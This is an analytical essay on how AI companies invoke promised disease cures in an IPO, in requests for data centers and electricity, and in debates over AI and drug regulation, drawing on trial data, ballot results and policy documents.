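American securities law holds companies to a much stricter standard for the facts they give investors than for their forecasts, and regulators do not vouch for either. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

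Investors can sue over false or misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Section 12(a)(2) covers the prospectus and other communications that offer the shares, which can include a recorded roadshow. Investors can win under either section without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But they must show that a statement was untrue or misleading when the company made it, which is difficult when the statement is a forecast.

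In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Amodei said "I think" and the founders wrote "we believe", so an investor would have to show that they did not believe what they said, or that they left out facts that made the opinion misleading. Courts also dismiss claims based on "puffery", vague optimism such as Amodei's "age of miracles" that no reasonable investor would rely on. His remark naming four diseases and a deadline is more specific, so a court might be less willing to call it puffery.

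Warnings give a company further protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which shields many forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it to defend the video. But courts had already developed a similar doctrine, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for an optimistic forecast. This is one reason prospectuses are so long and hedged. AnaptysBio, a biotech company, lists "believe", "will", "potentially" and "could" among the words that mark its forward-looking statements, and Anthropic's founders used all four in their sentences about cures.

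The distant deadline of Amodei's forecast also protects the company from lawsuits. Investors must bring claims under Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) within three years of the offering or sale, and private fraud suits within five years of the alleged violation. The forecast runs until late 2036, so it will be too late to sue over the video by the time everyone knows whether the cancer prediction came true.

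Modest claims about current products carry more legal risk than long-range forecasts. If Anthropic's work could not cut the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes, an investor could show that with evidence available today. The law therefore gives executives a reason to be careful about what they say their products do now, but leaves them much freer to talk about the next decade. This doesn't mean that Amodei is insincere, but lawyers may not have checked whether his forecast is realistic.

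### Does the financial motive make the promise false?

A company has a motive to tell investors it could cure cancer whether or not it could, so the motive alone doesn't show that the claim is false. Yet critics often reject such claims because they help companies raise money. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, said that using the forecast in an IPO pitch reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot.

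The motive does make the promise weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially sees a 10% chance that these diseases will be gone in a decade. If a disinterested expert would predict this in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of the cases where it is false, the expert's prediction should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. If an executive would also predict it in 90% of the true cases, but in 60% of the false ones because he believes in his product and needs capital, his prediction should raise the estimate from 10% to only about 14%. If he would predict it equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. In general, readers should give an interested speaker's promise less weight, but even giving it no weight only returns them to the estimate that the other evidence supports.

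The promise of cures is evidence that the cures won't come only if executives are more likely to make it when it is false. That can happen if a failing company has nothing else to sell, which seems to be what Elghandour suspects. This doesn't fit Anthropic well, since its revenue was growing very quickly. Amodei had also made much the same forecast in his 2024 essay, two years before the IPO. That is some evidence that he believes it, though Anthropic needed investors in 2024 too.

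Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, and the critics have motives too. Ricks sells drugs, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting AI companies. Their argument about the length of clinical trials is strong, and would be just as strong if Amodei made it, because anyone can check how long trials take.

A motive better explains how people present a claim. It may help explain why the most quoted line from the offering gives a date and leaves out the word "potentially", which the founders' letter includes without giving a date. People speak more loosely than they write, so the difference doesn't prove that the wording was calculated. But someone deciding how much to believe should start from the letter, which the same company wrote more carefully, and treat the video's extra confidence as salesmanship until Anthropic gives reasons for it.

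Even the first half of the critics' inference is uncertain, because nobody has shown how much money the promise of cures brought in. Anthropic used the promise in its pitch, and the day after its shares began trading, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* described curing disease as the company's plan for sustaining growth. But buyers may have cared mainly about software sales to businesses, and they could profit even if AI never cured a disease. The $1.75 trillion valuation is therefore poor evidence that investors believe in the cures.

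## Promises of cures in requests for data centers and electricity

Besides investors' money, AI companies need land, electricity and permits to build data centers, so they depend on governments and nearby residents. Executives have cited the prospect of curing diseases as one reason to support these projects, most prominently at the White House on January 21, 2025.

### The Stargate announcement

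That day President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The partners planned to build data centers and the power generation to run them, starting in Texas. They planned to spend $100 billion at first and hoped to reach $500 billion within four years. Trump promised executive orders to make sure the sites would have enough energy, as Gerut reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (2025).

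Trump asked Altman how AI would help fight disease. According to Gizmodo, Altman replied that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate", mentioning various cancers and heart disease. Ellison was more specific, saying that AI could find a dangerous cancer early from a blood test. A laboratory would then read the tumor's genes, and AI would help design a vaccine for that one patient. The vaccine would use mRNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making proteins. Fox Business' *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection* (2025) quoted him as saying that robots could make the vaccine "in about 48 hours".

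Altman gave no date or number. Ellison gave a figure of 48 hours, but did not say whether it covered only manufacturing or the patient's whole wait, or when patients could expect such a vaccine.

The companies had not needed these promises to start building. Boak and Miller noted in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (2025) that ten data centers were already under construction and that the press had reported on Stargate in March 2024. But OpenAI had complained to the Commerce Department a few months earlier that planning and permits for such projects could take a long time, especially for energy. The government could still help with those delays. The hope of cures may have made helping more attractive, though the White House also wanted to stay ahead of China and might have helped anyway.

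### Ten gigawatts

Eight months after the announcement, Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that ten gigawatts of computing might cure cancer, or might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. With too little computing, he argued, people would have to choose between the two. He offered no calculation for either task, and the two are unlikely to need the same amount, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

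A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Running ten gigawatts of computers nonstop for a year would take 87.6 terawatt-hours. That is about 2% of the little over 4,000 terawatt-hours the United States uses annually, or roughly as much as eight million American homes use. Altman did not say how long the computers would have to run. If finding the answer took a month, they would use about seven terawatt-hours.

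Altman was asking for much more than the 2% increase in electricity use that a country might well accept in exchange for a cure for cancer. In the same post, he proposed a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. A year's output, 52 gigawatts, would use about 456 terawatt-hours a year, or 11% of current American consumption, and the next year's output would add as much again. He wanted to build a lot of this, though not all of it, in the United States. His two examples, ten gigawatts for cancer and ten for tutoring, would account for only 20 weeks of output.

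The link between gigawatts and discoveries is also weak. In an earlier post, *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, going from one gigawatt to ten adds as much intelligence as going from ten to 100. Going from ten to 20 adds only about 30% as much, so each new data center contributes less than the one before. Altman argues in the same post that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last. That may be true of some problems, such as finding a drug target that everyone has missed, but it is less likely where researchers are waiting for patients' results.

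If a cure for cancer really did need ten gigawatts in 2025, it may need far less now because AI systems can be made more efficient. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), in which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, restates the case for building, gives an example. OpenAI changed how the software around one model handled context, and the model's score on a public reasoning test nearly tripled while it produced a sixth as much text.

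### How much of the computing goes to medicine

Paying customers usually decide how computing is used, but Altman's choice between cancer and tutoring assumes that somebody will assign it to one or the other. Friar wrote that OpenAI bases its investments on evidence such as growth in users, commitments from businesses, and revenue. She named no disease, and she listed science after customer support, software and contracts among the things customers want.

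She also did not say what share of OpenAI's computing goes to biomedical research. The closest figure she gave is that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens (small chunks of text) across OpenAI. That figure does not show the biomedical share, because a scientist can use a coding agent to analyze tumor data and a finance team can use it for budgets.

The companies can reasonably argue that medicine could benefit greatly even if it uses a small share of the computing. They train a general model once, and the same model can then write software for a bank and plan experiments for a cancer laboratory. If software customers pay for the training, cancer researchers get a better model than they could have afforded on their own.

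This reply is more convincing for training a model than for running it. Running Amodei's millions of "virtual biologists" would take additional computers, which every other customer would also want. As an invented example, suppose 1% of the computing goes to biomedical research. A state that approves ten gigawatts would then get 100 megawatts for medicine and 9,900 for everything else. The 100 megawatts might be very valuable, but they are a poor reason to approve the other 9,900, which should be judged on what they will be used for.

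When a company cites cures in its request for a data center, a legislator could ask how much of its computing went to biomedical research last year and how much the new site would add. The company could also promise to reserve a minimum share of its computing for that research, as a government science program can do for researchers, and publish the share every year.

### The vaccine that exists

Intismeran, a treatment from Moderna and Merck, is the closest match for the vaccine Ellison described. It is a vaccine in that it trains the immune system, but doctors give it to people who already have cancer, to stop the disease from coming back.

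PharmaVoice describes how companies make such vaccines. Doctors take a sample of the tumor, and a laboratory reads its genes and those of the patient's healthy blood cells, then compares them to find the tumor's mutations. Some mutations produce neoantigens, abnormal proteins that are absent from healthy cells and that the immune system could learn to attack. Moderna selects up to 34 neoantigens and makes mRNA with the instructions for building them. After an injection, the patient's own cells produce the neoantigens, and immune cells learn to attack anything that carries them.

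Holen, Moderna's head of cancer drug development, explained in *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI* (2023) that algorithms do two jobs in this process. One set searches a patient's mutations, which may number in the hundreds, and predicts which neoantigens are most likely to provoke an immune response. Another schedules production so that each patient's batch is ready on the right day. The first job is close to what Ellison had in mind. But both sets of algorithms are specialized tools that Moderna was already using in 2023, more than a year before the Stargate announcement.

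The first trial had only 16 patients, 12 with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four with lung cancer. The vaccine appeared safe and produced lasting immune responses, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the lead researcher works. A phase 2 trial followed, with 157 patients who had had surgery to remove their melanomas. All got pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, a drug that keeps cancer cells from evading the immune system, and two thirds also got the vaccine. Clinical Research News' *Moderna and Merck Report Five-Year Melanoma Data Showing Durable Benefit* (2026) reported that after five years, the vaccine group had a 49% lower risk of recurrence or death. But the trial was small, and patients and doctors knew who was getting the vaccine.

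The phase 3 trial fixed both problems. It had 1,137 patients, and those who did not get the vaccine received a placebo along with pembrolizumab. In October 2026 the companies reported that the vaccine had lowered the risk of recurrence or death by 42%. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive with no sign of the cancer, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group (Steinzor, 2026, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*). So of every 100 patients who got the vaccine, about 12 avoided a recurrence or death that they would otherwise have had by then. Another 70 would have been fine on pembrolizumab alone, and the remaining 18 had a recurrence or died.

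This is a very good result for a cancer drug, and it supports the medical half of Ellison's idea, that a vaccine made for one person's tumor can work. It is not yet a cure. Two years is too short to know whether the cancer will stay away, and the companies still lack the data to say whether patients live longer.

The result is also for melanoma, which has many mutations a vaccine can target. Nine days after Moderna and Merck announced in August that their trial had succeeded, BioNTech and Genentech stopped a trial of their own personalized vaccine in colorectal cancer because continuing was unlikely to show a benefit. That trial tested the vaccine without a partner drug like pembrolizumab, so the type of cancer may not be the only reason it failed. Ellison spoke of designing a vaccine "for every individual person", but nobody has shown this is possible for most cancers.

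### Forty-eight hours and six weeks

Moderna takes about six weeks to go from a patient's sample to the first dose, according to BioSpace's *Companies Confront Challenge of Making Bespoke mRNA Therapies Fast*. In 2019 it took 50 to 60 days. Six weeks is 21 times Ellison's 48 hours, though the comparison is unfair if he meant only the manufacturing.

The work done in the six weeks includes shipping samples, sequencing them, designing the vaccine, making it and checking its quality, though BioSpace doesn't say how long each step takes. An ordinary vaccine factory can make one huge batch and test it once, but Moderna has to make, purify and track a separate batch for each patient because a vaccine built for one person's tumor is probably useless to anyone else. Neither Holen nor Joe Margarones, who runs the digital side of the program, mentions a shortage of computing among the difficulties.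 AI already helps with scheduling, and more of it might save some days, but a bigger data center does not speed up chemical reactions or shipping.

Getting closer to 48 hours would help some patients a great deal. Melanoma that has spread tends to progress quickly, and Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, said the company began testing the vaccine in patients with it only once it could reliably deliver doses within six weeks. People with faster-growing cancers may be unable to wait six weeks.

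Faster manufacturing would not speed up the immune response, however. BioNTech's chief medical officer, Özlem Türeci, said the company's data show that an effective response takes six to eight weeks after vaccination. In the phase 3 trial of intismeran, the two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still getting their doses, and the benefit appeared only afterwards.

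Developing the drug took much longer than any of this. Holen wrote in late 2023 that Moderna and Merck had been working together for seven years. The phase 3 trial began in July 2023 and did not produce its first results until August 2026, because researchers had to recruit more than a thousand people and then wait to see whose cancer returned. The FDA had earlier discouraged Moderna from seeking accelerated approval, which would have let it apply before the phase 3 trial was finished. If every batch had taken 48 hours, each patient would have started treatment about 40 days sooner, in a development process that lasted roughly ten years.

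Better AI might help more by choosing better neoantigens. Protecting some of the 18 patients in 100 who relapsed or died anyway, or finding good targets in colorectal tumors, would matter far more than saving a few weeks. Holen hopes Moderna's algorithm will improve as the company learns which patients responded to which neoantigens. That would take more patient data, and a model for this one task may need only a tiny part of the computing capacity Stargate is building.

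Even then, the vaccine has to sell. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets thinks approval is likely but questions whether immunotherapy before surgery would work as well for less money. PharmaVoice points to Provenge, the only personalized cancer vaccine the FDA has approved. It launched in 2010 at $93,000, and manufacturing initially took up nearly 77% of that price. Its maker went bankrupt less than five years after the launch.

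### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in favor of them. The approved measures include five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of these 40 votes were on advisory questions with no legal force. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Reaching Altman's ten gigawatts would take 400 sites of that size.

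Places that vote on data center measures are likely to be ones where people are already angry, so the results exaggerate national opposition. The results may not exaggerate statewide opposition by much in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

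Trapnell lists voters' worries about data centers as water, electricity, land, noise and the strain on local grids, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds utility bills and pollution. Someone who fully believes Amodei's forecast could still vote no for any of these reasons, so the votes don't show that people doubt AI will cure cancer.

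The promise of cures gives a town very little reason to vote for a data center. If AI cures a disease, people in Ohio will be able to get the treatment whether the computers are in Ohio or Texas, but only the people next to a data center have to live with the noise of its cooling fans. Every town can reason this way, and if all of them refuse, companies will build less and any cures that depend on the computing will come later. A national legislator therefore has more reason than a town council to consider the medical argument. But the usual solution to this kind of problem is to pay the people who live nearby, for example through lower electricity bills, and that works whatever the data center is used for.

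The tech industry has been looking for a better message about data centers. *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), which is scathing about the effort, reports that local opposition threatened about $130 billion of projects in the first three months of the year. It quotes Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, who wrote in August 2026 that "we gotta figure out a new narrative on this data center thing". That same month, Zuckerberg published a long essay arguing that AI would free up people's time, and Amodei called the promise to cure cancer a cliché.

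Much of the newer advertising is about local benefits. The Data Center Coalition, which represents companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has bought more ads and commissioned reports on economic impact, according to MATR's *Data center industry PR efforts are intensifying even as public opposition surges* (2026). In Oregon, the group Oregon Connects ran a video whose narrator credited data centers with "unlocking a smarter power grid" and investing billions, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Pro-Data Center Ads Target Oregon, Here's Who's Behind Them* (2026). Similar videos appeared in Ohio, where the industry later lost all 21 votes.

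## Promises of cures in arguments over AI and drug regulation

In debates about regulation, people cite the promise of cures to argue that governments should not slow the development of AI and that they should approve the resulting drugs faster. A legislator can accept either demand and reject the other.

### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the first demand in its most extreme form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and that AI could fix many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths caused by blocking AI that would have prevented them are "a form of murder". Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen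 says* (2023) that he was due to attend a forum on AI eight days later, run by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

The word "any" makes the claim too strong, since a rule that delays an image generator for six months probably harms no patients. Murder also normally means killing on purpose, and a senator who votes for a safety test does not intend to kill anyone. But if a rule delays a treatment that works, people will die who would have lived, and those deaths count against the rule even though nobody can name the victims.

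Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg's essay in August 2026 by asking governments to help bring about a pause on advanced AI. But he also wanted "scientific breakthroughs with controllable AI tools", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so even a prominent supporter of a pause wants to keep AI in medicine. Andreessen could answer that the cures will come from the models Aguirre wants to pause, but he would need evidence for that.

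His manifesto doesn't criticize any particular law. To use his argument against a bill, someone has to show which provision would delay which research.

### What the lobbyists wrote

California's SB 1047 gave the AI industry an opportunity to use promised cures as an argument against regulation. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. The opponents' letters are a useful record of the case against the bill because their writers had every reason to use their best arguments.

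Less than ten months after the manifesto, Andreessen's firm sent a 14-page letter, a16z (2024). In it, the firm's chief legal officer argued that the bill would burden start-ups, expose founders to criminal penalties, interfere with interstate commerce and help China catch up. The letter never mentions cures, and the closest it comes to the manifesto is a reference to "broad social benefits".

OpenAI's letter (OpenAI, 2024) also does not mention medicine. The company argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation, and that engineers might leave California. This is the basic case for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, and it does not depend on whether AI will cure anything. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticized any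 of its provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Two trade groups did bring up medicine. The National Venture Capital Association's letter, NVCA (2024), begins with jobs and tax revenue and mentions "improving medicine" in its last sentence, alongside climate change and economic growth. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) went further, stating that AI could bring medical advances against conditions like Alzheimer's and that the bill "threatens those advances". It also listed chats with historical figures and new films among the threatened advances, and it doesn't explain how the bill would slow Alzheimer's research.

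The most specific medical objection came from Cole Roberts, who runs a small health AI company called Tulip Trials. In a comment attached to an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, he wrote that his work depended on open-source models and that the bill would slow down "life-saving treatments". The letter itself is about open-source AI, investment and small businesses. The computer scientists Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez were the first of its 228 signatories.

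Altman was just as restrained before Congress. At the White House in January 2025, he had predicted that diseases would get cured at an unprecedented rate. His written statement to a Senate committee that May, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), promised no cures. He wrote that in 2026 AI "may unlock" scientific breakthroughs in climate, health and national security. He mainly asked for more infrastructure and for policies that would keep America ahead of authoritarian countries.

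Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay follows the same pattern. He hopes AI will help cure disease, but his argument against slowing the release of American models "even by a month" is that foreign companies could take the lead.

These documents are a small sample, and lawyers writing about a bill's wording have less reason to make grand promises than executives on television do. Still, the documents suggest that cures are a minor argument in formal lobbying against AI laws, because most of the arguments in these letters don't depend on AI producing cures.

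### Would AI laws delay medical research?

SB 1047 would have had little direct effect on most medical AI. According to a16z, the bill's supporters said it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z disputed this, because the bill also covered modified copies of such models regardless of what the copies cost. But the firm's examples of models above one of the bill's computing thresholds were general-purpose models from Google and Meta, and probably one from OpenAI. A university training a model to predict whether a compound is toxic would normally use far less computing.

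The bill could have harmed health companies indirectly, as Roberts' complaint suggests. A health company may build its product on a large open-source model that someone else trained. It would have suffered if the bill had made the developer afraid to publish the next model, or if California's attorney general had forced a model to be shut down. This is the best medical argument against the bill. It is hard to say how much such a loss would have delayed any treatment, since the company could have kept using an older model or paid for a closed one.

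The state laws that did pass are milder. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Publishing a safety plan takes staff time, but it shouldn't stop biologists from using a model.

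Binding tests before release are more likely to cause delay. If testing delayed a new model by two months, scientists would spend those months using the previous one. The conflict is sharpest over biological weapons, because a model that is unusually good at designing drugs may also be unusually good at designing poisons or pathogens. A government that blocked such a model would also deny it to the scientists who could use it best. Giving access only to vetted laboratories would reduce this problem, but would require someone to vet them.

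The federal government has already cut off access to frontier models once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Fable was back by July 2, when Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, called American AI policy "still a mess". A cancer laboratory in Europe that relied on Fable would have lost it for almost three weeks. Anyone who thinks regulation delays cures could ask such laboratories what work they had to stop, and their answers would be better evidence than the letters about SB 1047 contain.

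### Amodei's two kinds of regulation

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues for stricter regulation of AI and looser regulation of medicine. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. In medicine, he worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss a danger.

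David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for slow bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Another criticism is that such rules would protect Anthropic, because large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, takes this seriously but thinks Amodei is sincere, since he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Amodei is the best-known advocate of AI cures and is asking for more regulation of AI, so believing in the cures does not commit anyone to deregulation.

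His two demands may look inconsistent, especially since he names drugs, along with cars and airplanes, as a model for regulating AI. He argues that AI creates new dangers quickly and nobody has experience handling them, while drug regulators have long experience but built their system for a slower supply of new drugs. Another good reason to treat the two differently is that a dangerous AI model could harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can pull it from the market.

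Section 3 of Amodei's essay makes proposals for drug regulators. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. He writes that a drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites a longer average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval. Amodei thinks the new drugs would overload the regulatory system without reform.

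Three of his suggestions show what reform could involve:

- **Simulated toxicology.** Companies now test new drugs for harmful effects in more than one species of animal. An AI model could instead predict from a molecule's structure and related data whether it will, say, damage the liver.
- **Synthetic control arms.** Researchers could replace some of a trial's comparison group with records of similar past patients, or with a model's prediction of how untreated patients would have done, and so recruit fewer people.
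- **Surrogate endpoints.** AI could help find new ones that regulators can trust. Amodei considers this particularly important for aging and for diseases that destroy brain cells.

He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would justify accepting these methods later, so that companies can stop doing unnecessary tests soon after a replacement is shown to work. This is sensible, and little would be lost if the replacements never work. For toxicology, a regulator could test the model on old drugs whose effects in people are known but withheld from it, and see whether it predicts those effects better than the animal tests did.

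The methods will be weakest, however, for the drugs Amodei is most excited about. He expects AI to invent entirely new forms of therapy, and a model trained on the side effects of ordinary drugs may predict their side effects poorly. Synthetic control arms can also mislead. In the melanoma vaccine trial, 70% of the placebo group were doing well after two years, about 12 percentage points fewer than in the vaccine group. If the researchers had replaced the placebo group with old records suggesting 75%, they would have seen a gap of only 7 points. Records suggesting 65% would have made the vaccine look much better than it is.

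Amodei's last request is the riskiest. He wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms" for approving drugs early, and regulators who avoid "excessive skepticism" when a treatment unexpectedly works very well. He also wants to avoid snake-oil drugs, but he doesn't specify how strong the early evidence should be. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, agrees that the FDA cannot evaluate every AI-generated drug using an old template, but it reasonably insists that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

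Zuckerberg's proposal is much shorter and doesn't name any test or rule he would drop. In the Meta essay, he called for "streamlining how the FDA and other regulators test and approve new treatments", mainly as a defense against biological weapons. He argues that if AI makes it easier to create a dangerous pathogen, society will need vaccines and cures quickly, and that faster drug discovery would require streamlining anyway. The pathogen argument is a good reason for emergency procedures during an outbreak, but a weaker one for changing how the FDA tests a drug for arthritis.

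### A better drug can still take years to test

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take about one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he has confused a drug's chance of success, now about 10% for drugs entering trials, with the time a trial takes. However good the drug is, researchers still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see its effects.

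Teslo's best evidence is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in older women. Scientists can imitate it well in rats by removing their ovaries, so they have a good idea which drugs will work. About 84% of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, which suggests that better predictions aren't enough to attract companies. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap existing drugs may also put companies off, which makes the example weaker evidence than Teslo suggests.

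Amodei's partial answer is that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. Suppose 2% of patients on a placebo break a hip within three years. A trial would need about 7,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents 40% of those fractures, but only about 1,000 for a drug that prevents 90%. The smaller trial would save a great deal of money and recruiting time. But both trials would have to follow their patients for three years, so Teslo is right about follow-up time, the part of the delay that matters most for slow diseases.

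Teslo wants more early trials in people and quicker permission to start them, rather than less demanding trials. In the United States, a company generally needs approval from an ethics board and must also submit an application to the FDA before a phase 1 trial. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect a trial or stop it. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian trials start about twice as fast. She would adopt the Australian system for most ordinary drugs, give ethics boards more scientific expertise, and let the FDA intervene in high-risk cases such as new gene therapies.

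Her proposal would also help AI. Most models for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals, which poorly predict what happens in people. Small early trials produce human data that could improve the next model, so a country that runs more of them may also get better AI-designed drugs. China already runs early trials faster and more cheaply, Swissinfo reported. But under her proposal, one fewer set of reviewers would check the plan before volunteers take an untested drug. Injury figures from Australian trials would help a legislator judge how much risk that adds, and would be more useful than informal estimates of speed.

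Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and an application for approval is "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administration. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reported that the agency was testing a way to follow trial results as they come in, instead of waiting for the company to collect and analyze them. Reducing the dead time doesn't require a weaker standard of proof, so supporters of Amodei and supporters of Teslo should both be able to accept it.

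### When a surrogate endpoint can be trusted

Amodei and Teslo also agree on the need for better surrogate endpoints. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumors. The FDA relies on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumors. Surrogates shorten trials, which leaves a company more years to sell the drug before its patent expires. A good surrogate can therefore lead companies to work on diseases they would otherwise ignore.

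Approving drugs based on a poor proxy for survival can kill people. In the 1980s the FDA approved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. But in a large randomized trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died after about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, as Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. The drugs improved the heartbeats doctors were measuring but more than doubled the death rate.

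Bone mineral density has worked as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Researchers pooled past trials and found that drugs which raised density more also prevented more fractures, so future trials can measure density with a scan instead of waiting for fractures. Getting regulators to accept this took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered company data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process rather than the science. Legislators could address all of these problems now, for example by paying for the analysis and requiring companies to share old trial data.

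But even bone density doesn't always predict fractures. In a 1990 trial by Riggs and colleagues, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere became more common. The denser bone was apparently no stronger. Researchers can trust bone density for the kinds of drugs where they have already checked it against fracture rates, but should be more careful with a drug that works in a new way.

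This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because he expects AI to produce many drugs that work in new ways. AI could search large sets of patient data for promising surrogates, but Transformer points out that the data to validate them has to come from human trials, which for now run at their usual speed. The FDA's accelerated approval program already offers a compromise. It can allow a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a surrogate while the company continues to study whether patients benefit. If regulators use the program more often for AI-designed drugs, they will also have to withdraw drugs more often when later results disappoint, over the objections of companies and of patients who believe the drugs are helping them.

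## Government AI-for-science programs built on the same argument

Governments also fund programs on the premise that AI will speed up discovery. The main American program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the program. It has 17 national laboratories and, as of late 2025, managed the three fastest supercomputers in the world.

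### What the Genesis Mission builds

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform", meant to combine supercomputers and cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. In principle, a biologist could ask a model to propose a hundred versions of an enzyme, have robots make and test them, and give the results back to the model for another round.

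The order also set deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

- **60 days:** list at least 20 scientific challenges.
- **90 days:** identify the computers available.
- **120 days:** choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more.
- **240 days:** review the robotic laboratories.
- **270 days:** try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge.
- **One year:** report to the President on progress, and do so every year afterwards.

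The department could meet all of these deadlines without discovering anything. That is reasonable for a first year, but meeting them would be little evidence that the program works.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 challenges. Nine have the word "nuclear" in their titles, and none names a disease. The closest to medicine is a biotechnology challenge that is mostly about biofuels and industrial chemicals.

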